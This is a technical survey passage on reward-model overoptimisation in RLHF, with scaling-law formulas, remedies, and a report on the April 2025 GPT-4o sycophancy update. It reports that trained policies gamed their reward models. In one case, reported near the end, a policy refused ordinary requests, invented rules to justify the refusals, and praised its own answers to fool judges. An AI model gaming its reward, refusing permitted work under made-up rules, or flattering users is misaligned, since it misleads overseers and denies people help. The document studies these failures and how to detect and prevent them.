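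Developers can also correct a finished reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a small trained correction to the model's score. The correction is based on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 81.3% of the harmlessness preferences flipped by added warnings and endorsements, but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrases. The version for paraphrases also reversed 6.2% of the preferences that were correct on the original text. Suppressing the suspicious features instead restored 29.5% of the preferences flipped by paraphrases but reversed 14.2% of the correct ones.

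## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

Premise 4 also covers the responses a policy produces after training against the reward model. These are harder to score correctly than an ordinary sample of new responses, because optimisation selects for high scores and so favours responses the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

### How optimisation creates its own shift

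Suppose a policy writes five answers to a question about taking two medicines together. The gold reward is an answer's true quality, the proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the error is the difference between them.

| Answer | Gold reward | Error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but incomplete | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mostly beside the point | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Correct and complete | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
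| Correct except for one detail | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Confident, well formatted and wrong | −1.0 | +3.0 | 2.0 |

The reward model's errors on the first four answers are small and it ranks them correctly, so best-of-4 returns the correct and complete answer. Best-of-5 returns the fifth answer, which is the worst. The proxy reward of the selected answer rises from 1.7 to 2.0, while its gold reward falls from 2.0 to −1.0.

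A held-out test could easily miss reward model errors that a policy can exploit. If 1% of the policy's answers are confident, well formatted and wrong, and the reward model scores them above all others, they appear in only about 2% of random pairs. The reward model could still have a pairwise accuracy of 98%. But best-of-N returns such an answer whenever one is among the N sampled. The chance of that is 4% for N = 4, 15% for 16, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256.

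Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes what the policy writes. If one batch contains answers that the reward model overrates, the update makes such answers more common in the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy learns from samples from its own changing distribution.

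### How the gold reward rises and falls

Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen the effect, but measuring it precisely with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human judges.

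"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

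Simple formulas fit the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Then

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Halving β would double the height of the peak.

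The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak in this example corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More capable policies therefore didn't exploit the same reward model faster, though the team tested only two sizes.

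#### Why the gold reward falls

Random error alone would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Half of any increase in the proxy reward is then a real improvement, so the gold reward keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy reward.

A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, longer answers in the training pairs might always be better up to a length that few of them exceed. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind to explain most of the fall. They didn't expect their policies to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their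 formulas might not hold for policies that could.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

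#### KL divergence and the amount of optimisation

The same KL divergence can represent very different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold reward, and also to start lowering it. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold reward curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

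*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest possible increase in reward for a given KL divergence and shows that this limit does not grow exactly as the square root of KL. On safety prompts, for divergences up to about 9, the limit was 2.76. Best-of-N reached 2.72, while the best GRPO and PPO runs reached 2.12 and 2.08. These figures measure the learned reward, so a method closer to the limit is also more efficient at finding the reward model's mistakes.

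### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

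√min{log M, K}.

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. With few comparisons, allowing more optimisation adds no benefit and risks overoptimisation. If the KL budget is small, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons.

#### The argument behind the formula

The theory assumes that the gold reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

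Picking the best of N random responses illustrates the KL limit. It uses a KL divergence of about log N, and the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), so a KL budget of K allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The formal proof covers every policy, not just best-of-N. It shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ.

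The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The policy can at best pick the best of the 2pM responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The team also proves that a suitable dataset can come within a constant factor of these limits. In their construction, labelers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The policy then draws a random subset of the responses that suit the prompt and picks the one that wins most often.

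The fraction p represents how much prompts overlap, and so how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p is 0.01, only about one in a hundred of the compared responses suits a new prompt, so 300,000 comparisons help about as much as 3,000 fully relevant ones.

#### The experiment

To test the formula, the team used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold standard. It labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The team trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, the team applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

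With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across proxy sizes, noise levels and two optimisation methods, the √log M curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%, even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the square root. A curve based on log M alone explained 99.0% in the main test and did slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. Each fit used only ten trained models. The team simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses, and nobody has yet tested the formula with human labels or with a policy trained against the proxy.

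#### What this means for collecting more data

When the data are the binding limit, the formula implies the following gains if p is 1 and the small additive terms are ignored.

| Comparisons | √log M | Attainable gain relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| 4,800 | 2.91 | 1.15 |
| 38,400 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 1.40 |
| 60 billion | 4.98 | 1.97 |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. If p is smaller, early growth is faster because few of the first comparisons are relevant to a new prompt, but growth slows in the same way.

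Premise 5, that more data and larger models shrink the remaining error, therefore holds only in a weak form. Additional comparisons keep helping, but the benefit to the policy grows far more slowly than the dataset. WorldPM's power laws describe the loss on test pairs, which can fall steadily even while the policy's gains grow slowly. The result is also partly favourable for scalability, because in this idealised calculation 600 comparisons already provide about 70% of the gain available from 300,000.

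The theory may be too pessimistic about real reward models, which can judge a new response by its similarity to labelled ones. The theory accounts for this generalisation only through p. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs before they know anything about the rewards, but collecting comparisons where the current reward model is most likely to fail could be more efficient.

### Why a low average error doesn't limit the damage

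The average error on the starting policy's responses can be tiny while the optimised policy does great harm. To see why, consider the policy that maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ. It has an exact formula:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, the best policy for the proxy is the best policy for the gold reward with each response's probability multiplied by exp(error/λ) and then rescaled. Reducing λ increases the error's effect exponentially, unless the error is the same for every response to a prompt.

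Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's responses have a proxy reward of 0 and a gold reward of 0. The other 0.1% are harmful and have a gold reward of −5, but the reward model gives them a proxy reward of +5.

| KL penalty λ | Share of harmful responses | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.1% | −0.005 |
| 2 | 1.2% | −0.06 |
| 1 | 12.9% | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | −4.78 |

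The reward model is wrong about only one response in a thousand. Its accuracy on the starting distribution is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how strongly the policy is optimised against it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in gold reward is at most a constant times the typical size of the error on the starting policy's responses. But that constant can reach almost a billion if all rewards lie between −5 and 5 and λ is 0.5. A low average error therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the error is extremely low or the optimisation is very weak.

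Experiments also show that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary reward model with the paper's own method, InfoRM. When both used Mistral-7B, the ordinary model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs was 73.7% and InfoRM's was 73.6%. But when GPT-4 judged the resulting policies on helpfulness prompts, the one trained against InfoRM won 75.5% of comparisons and lost 8.6%. With Llama3-8B the margin was smaller, at 40.5% wins and 20.1% losses.

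#### What rankings leave uncontrolled

Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that pairwise training makes the problem worse because it doesn't limit the size of the reward model's error. In their example, labelers compare helpful answers only with each other and refusals only with each other. This is the poor connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues described. If the reward model scores every helpful answer 1 point too high and every refusal 1 point too low, then with λ = 0.5 the policy makes helpful answers about 55 times as likely, relative to refusals, as they should be.

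Such gaps in the data could arise in practice if, for example, labelers compare answers that use a search engine only with other such answers, or step-by-step solutions only with other step-by-step solutions.

The argument is weaker when comparisons link all the responses and labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, because enough data then determine the difference in reward between any two responses. The team recommends recording how strongly labelers prefer one response to another, but this would not fix the errors in their example. Those errors leave the differences in reward within each group unchanged, so developers would need comparisons between the groups or ratings on an absolute scale.

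### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a widely reported failure involving a reward signal based on what users liked. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

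According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, and it launched the update based on the positive results.

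The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, may have combined to produce the behaviour. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

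Calling this overoptimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured is a further inference, because OpenAI published no curves of proxy and gold reward and didn't say how it converted the ratings into a reward. Users also give thumbs-up ratings to one answer at a time, so the case isn't direct evidence about preference pairs. It does show that a policy can improve by a measure of user approval while becoming worse by the developer's own standards. The advance test with users didn't reveal the problem, probably because it also measured what people liked.

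### Remedies and how well they work

#### Limiting the KL divergence

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and had a language model compare its summaries with human ones. The starting policy won 25.6% of comparisons. PPO reduced this to 7.2% without the penalty, at a final KL divergence of 193, and raised it to 40.2% with the penalty, at a final KL divergence of 9.

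A limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point mainly stops optimisation before it does too much damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on that distance, with or without a penalty on it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Developers also have to choose the limit without seeing the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), but p is unknown in practice, and methods use KL divergence at different rates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and recommends combining limits on the policy with changes to the reward itself.

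#### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to responses that its training data don't support. The summarisation team's method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, it samples responses from the starting policy and picks the highest-scoring one. Training then lowers that response's score relative to that of a reference response, while still applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the original pairs. The score falls if the labels don't support it, but if they do, lowering it increases the Bradley–Terry loss, which counteracts the change.

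In the medicines example, the confident wrong answer would probably lose its inflated score, because it wins every best-of-N selection and nothing in the labels supports such a high score. On the summarisation task, best-of-64 won 39.2% of comparisons with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. PPO without a KL penalty won 40.8%, although the policy reached a KL divergence of 114. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, and a strict limit can exclude good policies.

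However, the result was almost the same as the 40.2% from an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Using both defences gave only 36.0%, so the survey's advice to combine them doesn't hold for every method. The experiments used models of 1 billion parameters, and the theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the preference data. Pessimism can also penalise an excellent response because it is unlike anything in the data.

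Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in gold reward from optimising against the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n models, if the models' errors are independent and average zero. Averaging can't remove errors that the models share, and models trained on the same pairs are likely to share many.

#### Detecting overoptimisation with an information bottleneck

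Miao and colleagues try to detect overoptimised responses from the reward model's internal representation. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a small set of numbers before computing the score. Its loss rewards keeping information that predicts the preference label and penalises keeping anything else. This compression is called an information bottleneck.

The team then measures how far each of the policy's new responses lies from the centre of the starting policy's responses in this compressed representation. The measure allows for how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently far from the centre. The share of such outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, which gives developers a signal to stop. They can also reduce a response's reward during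 training according to its distance from the centre.

With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. The improvement over ordinary training with a KL penalty came mostly on helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty appears to restrict the policy too much.

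In the detection test, GPT-4 checked for known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the question. The results therefore don't show whether the method would detect a new kind of exploitation, or one that stays close to the starting policy's normal behaviour, as mild flattery might.

#### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimising the policy. In the medicines example, labelers would see the confident wrong answer as soon as the policy began to favour it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining the reward model among the main approaches to overoptimisation.

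Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.4 and the policy moves a distance of 10, which is a KL divergence of 100. With a single reward model, the policy ends well past the peak, with a gold reward of about 0.8. With four rounds, the final gold reward is about 6.3. Each round starts near the data that the current reward model was trained on, so the policy never moves far from that data.

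This result was calculated, not tested by experiment. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The extra term also doesn't reduce the part of the error that affects α, such as random noise in the scores.

As with shifts to new domains, people have to keep labelling new responses, and the fresh labels help only if people judge those responses correctly. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release gave OpenAI fresh feedback on the policy's own outputs, and they liked the update.

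## Alternatives to training on chosen and rejected pairs

Fresh comparisons keep a reward model up to date with the policy's current responses, but each comparison still records only which response was preferred. Other methods take the reward from a program, a written judgment, a list of criteria or a reference answer. Each method strengthens some of the premises that pairs leave weak, but has requirements that pairs don't.

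### Answers that a program can check

In maths and coding, a program can often compute the reward. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Where this works, premises 2 and 3 hold. A score of 1 means the same thing for every prompt, so there is no arbitrary constant, and the score depends on the prompt because each problem has its own answer or tests. The check also stays fixed while the policy changes, although a policy can still learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

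A correct answer is good evidence of correct reasoning only if the answer is hard to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that developers therefore often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false problems from the training data or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer.

The main limitation of training on checkable tasks is that many tasks are hard to check. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that rules for judging writing or translation are complicated and hard to design in advance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a medical answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe at once. Training on checkable tasks may not help much with these other tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*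 warns that a model trained heavily on maths or code can still fail at legal analysis or scientific diagnosis, and recommends testing it on several kinds of task.

### Reward models that reason before they judge

Generative reward models can judge any response that a language model can discuss. In an early version, described in *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason in writing about two responses and then name the better one. They labeled the reasoning as chosen if the verdict matched the dataset's label and as rejected if it didn't. They then used DPO on these examples to train the model to reason in ways that led to correct verdicts.

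Reasoning helped most under distribution shift. After training on maths, code and logic problems, the reasoning judge was right on 90.2% of held-out pairs, compared with about 94% for a conventional Bradley–Terry model. But on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry model did worse than guessing. This is evidence that reasoning can strengthen premise 4, though it requires more compute. Each verdict was a majority vote over 32 written judgments, and the voting added 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points to the judge's accuracy.

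Scalar models have since improved a great deal. The table compares recent models built on Qwen3-8B. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the scalar model's results. The generative models are STEP-GRM (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026) and RightDiff (Chen, Huang and colleagues, *RightDiff*, 2026).

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
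| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| STEP-GRM | Generative | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| RightDiff | Generative | 86.1% | 76.1% |

The *RightDiff* paper says its model surpasses all open-source reward models, but its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Skywork's developers had 26 million curated pairs, while RightDiff was trained on about 55,000.

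Generative reward models may gain more from size than scalar ones. On the seven test sets in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the best scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8%. The paper's own generative models averaged 63.4% with 7 billion parameters and 73.0% with 32 billion. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two types by training a scalar model to score a response after reading written reasoning about it, and reports 82.8% on RM-Bench.

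### Whether writing a judgment makes the model use the prompt

Mahan and colleagues give an example of how training changed a judge's reasoning. A user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. Before training, the judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. After training, its reasoning referred back to the request for two animals, and it chose the shorter list.

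One example doesn't establish a general pattern, and on RMGAP's requests for different styles, even a very large generative model did not clearly beat a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. But a judge's feedback depends on how much of the task it can see. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a language model acting as a judge. When the judge could not see the constraints on the answers, the revisions were worse than the originals, and on instruction-following tasks they got worse with each round. This happened even when the judge could see the user's request. Across three judges, the information the judge was given affected the results more than the choice of judge.

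A generative reward model that is given the whole prompt may still not base its verdict on it. If training rewards only the correct verdict, the model can choose the longer response and then write a plausible justification. The pairwise loss has the same weakness. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, meaning critiques that didn't match the main points people had made about the same responses. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have raised valid points that people hadn't mentioned. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

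Training a model on verdicts alone can make its judgments on individual criteria less accurate, even as its final verdicts improve. In STEP-GRM's comparison of a model before and after such training, verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

### Training on the reasons as well as the verdict

One remedy is to learn from human-written critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the generative model a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as a human critique. This addresses premise 2 because a critique contains much more information than a label. For example, it can show that a response lost because it contained a factual error and not because it was short.

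Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed. This model had to keep learning during training because its accuracy fell as the reward model's critiques changed. The premise 4 problem therefore also applies to the model that evaluates the reward model.

The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about 1.9 points and had a larger effect on policies. The team trained one policy with this reward model and another with a version trained only on verdicts. When four language models compared the two policies' responses, the first policy won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%. Its responses were also shorter, so its advantage did not come from length.

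STEP-GRM checks a reward model's reasoning without human critiques. The reward model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the responses, and gives a verdict on each criterion before giving a final verdict. A separate model checks each criterion's verdict. It receives only one criterion at a time and never the final verdict, so it can't simply copy the overall choice. With this check and guidance from reference rubrics, accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and to 76.7% on final verdicts.

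In RightDiff's training, the model instead lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, and writes criteria based on the material ones. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

### Training a policy against a reasoning judge

Higher accuracy matters for alignment only if it holds up when a policy is trained against the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design like Gao and colleagues'. The gold judge, the language model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models were trained to imitate its scores and then used as judges to train policies. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The table shows how closely each one agreed with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect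 agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate | 0.88 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion parameters, immediate, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.86 | Never becomes high |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.86 | Keeps rising |
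| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.89 | Keeps rising |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge didn't predict whether policies trained against it would overoptimise. The 14-billion-parameter immediate judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies trained against the immediate judge overoptimised. Larger immediate judges only delayed overoptimisation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

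When the team read the responses, it found that the reasoning judges had only appeared to solve the problem. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and add text praising its own response. All of the more than 100 responses the team inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave them high scores, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against such tricks. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

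The reasoning judges had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably missed the same errors. A policy that learned to deceive a reasoning judge could then deceive the gold judge too. This also complicates Raychev and colleagues' finding that immediate judges trained better story-writing policies than reasoning judges did, because both experiments relied on a language model to compare the policies, and a high score from such a model can be worthless. Reasoning therefore doesn't secure premise 4, and it can hide a failure from anyone who looks only at the scores.

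### Rubrics written for each prompt

A generative reward model can write its own criteria, but developers can also supply a rubric with each prompt. A language model then decides which criteria a response meets. The simplest version, which *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses to assess instruction following, scores a response by the share of the prompt's constraints that it satisfies. Other rubrics give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for things a response should avoid:

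reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines in one sentence. The rubric gives a weight of 4 to saying that vaccines prepare the immune system, 4 to using one sentence, and −2 to making a false claim. An accurate one-sentence answer scores 10/10, or 1.0. An accurate long answer scores (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6. If the user asks for a detailed explanation instead, a criterion for describing how immune memory forms replaces the one-sentence criterion. The long answer then scores 1.0 and the short one 0.6.

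The rubric addresses premise 3 by turning the prompt's requirements into criteria, so even a judge that reads only the response and the rubric will change its ranking when the prompt changes. The score also has a fixed range, although 0.6 on a demanding rubric may represent a better answer than 0.6 on an easy one. But the method needs a good rubric for every prompt and a judge that applies it correctly.

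#### When the judge applies the rubric badly

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met in a response. They then measured how many of these criteria were rejected by all three frontier models on a panel, and gave more weight to the more important criteria.

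| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent new progress was false. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

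The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that a response didn't make, or gave credit for a related but different point. Rubric writers could avoid some of these errors by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

The team also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how probable the same answers would have been without it. As the policy learns the rubrics' criteria, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. The weak judge's score kept rising, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

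#### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. After training on medical questions with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

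The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain. It is much easier to list facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a criterion that rewards advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence at the end of every answer. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell slightly for correctness and things to avoid. The evidence is correlational, since the team did not retrain a policy with more balanced rubrics.

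Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to adapt to particular criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training starts, and is the only one of the three approaches that could supply a missing criterion.

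### Comparing a response with a reference answer

Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, trains a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same policy before the model sees any human preferences. The idea comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In that formula, as in DPO's implicit reward, a response's reward depends on how much more probable the response is under the target policy than under the starting policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. A reward therefore describes how a policy should change to reach its target. A model that can measure the difference between policies could provide such a reward for any target, whatever standard of quality the target reflects.

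For the opening of each text in the pretraining data, one language model writes two continuations and a different model writes a third. The reward model reads the opening with two of the continuations at a time, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score a pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. Because nobody has to label the data, the team could produce 3.6 trillion tokens of it, using 184 language models and training checkpoints.

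Afterwards, people rank three responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes the reference. The reward model compares each of the other two with the reference and learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, it scores the policy's response against a reference answer to the same prompt.

#### Scaling and benchmark results

In tests with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss followed a power law:

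loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 9%, and ten times as much computation cut it by about 8%. This supports premise 5, but only for the task of telling policies apart. In preference tests, the final models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed about equally well, although the larger one usually trained better policies.

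The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model chose the preferred response in 81.0% of science and technology comparisons and 85.5% of creative writing comparisons. The leading conventional models the team tested scored 54.8% and 57.9%. POLAR had an advantage in this test because it received the top-ranked response as a reference and only had to order the next two. The team also tried giving the other models the reference and reported whichever result was better, but those models had not been trained with references.

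The reinforcement learning results are more informative. The team trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with different 7-billion-parameter reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Conventional reward model | 59.7 |
| Reward model with references but without POLAR pretraining | 60.8 |
| POLAR | 63.2 |
| Supervised training on the reference answers | 56.4 |

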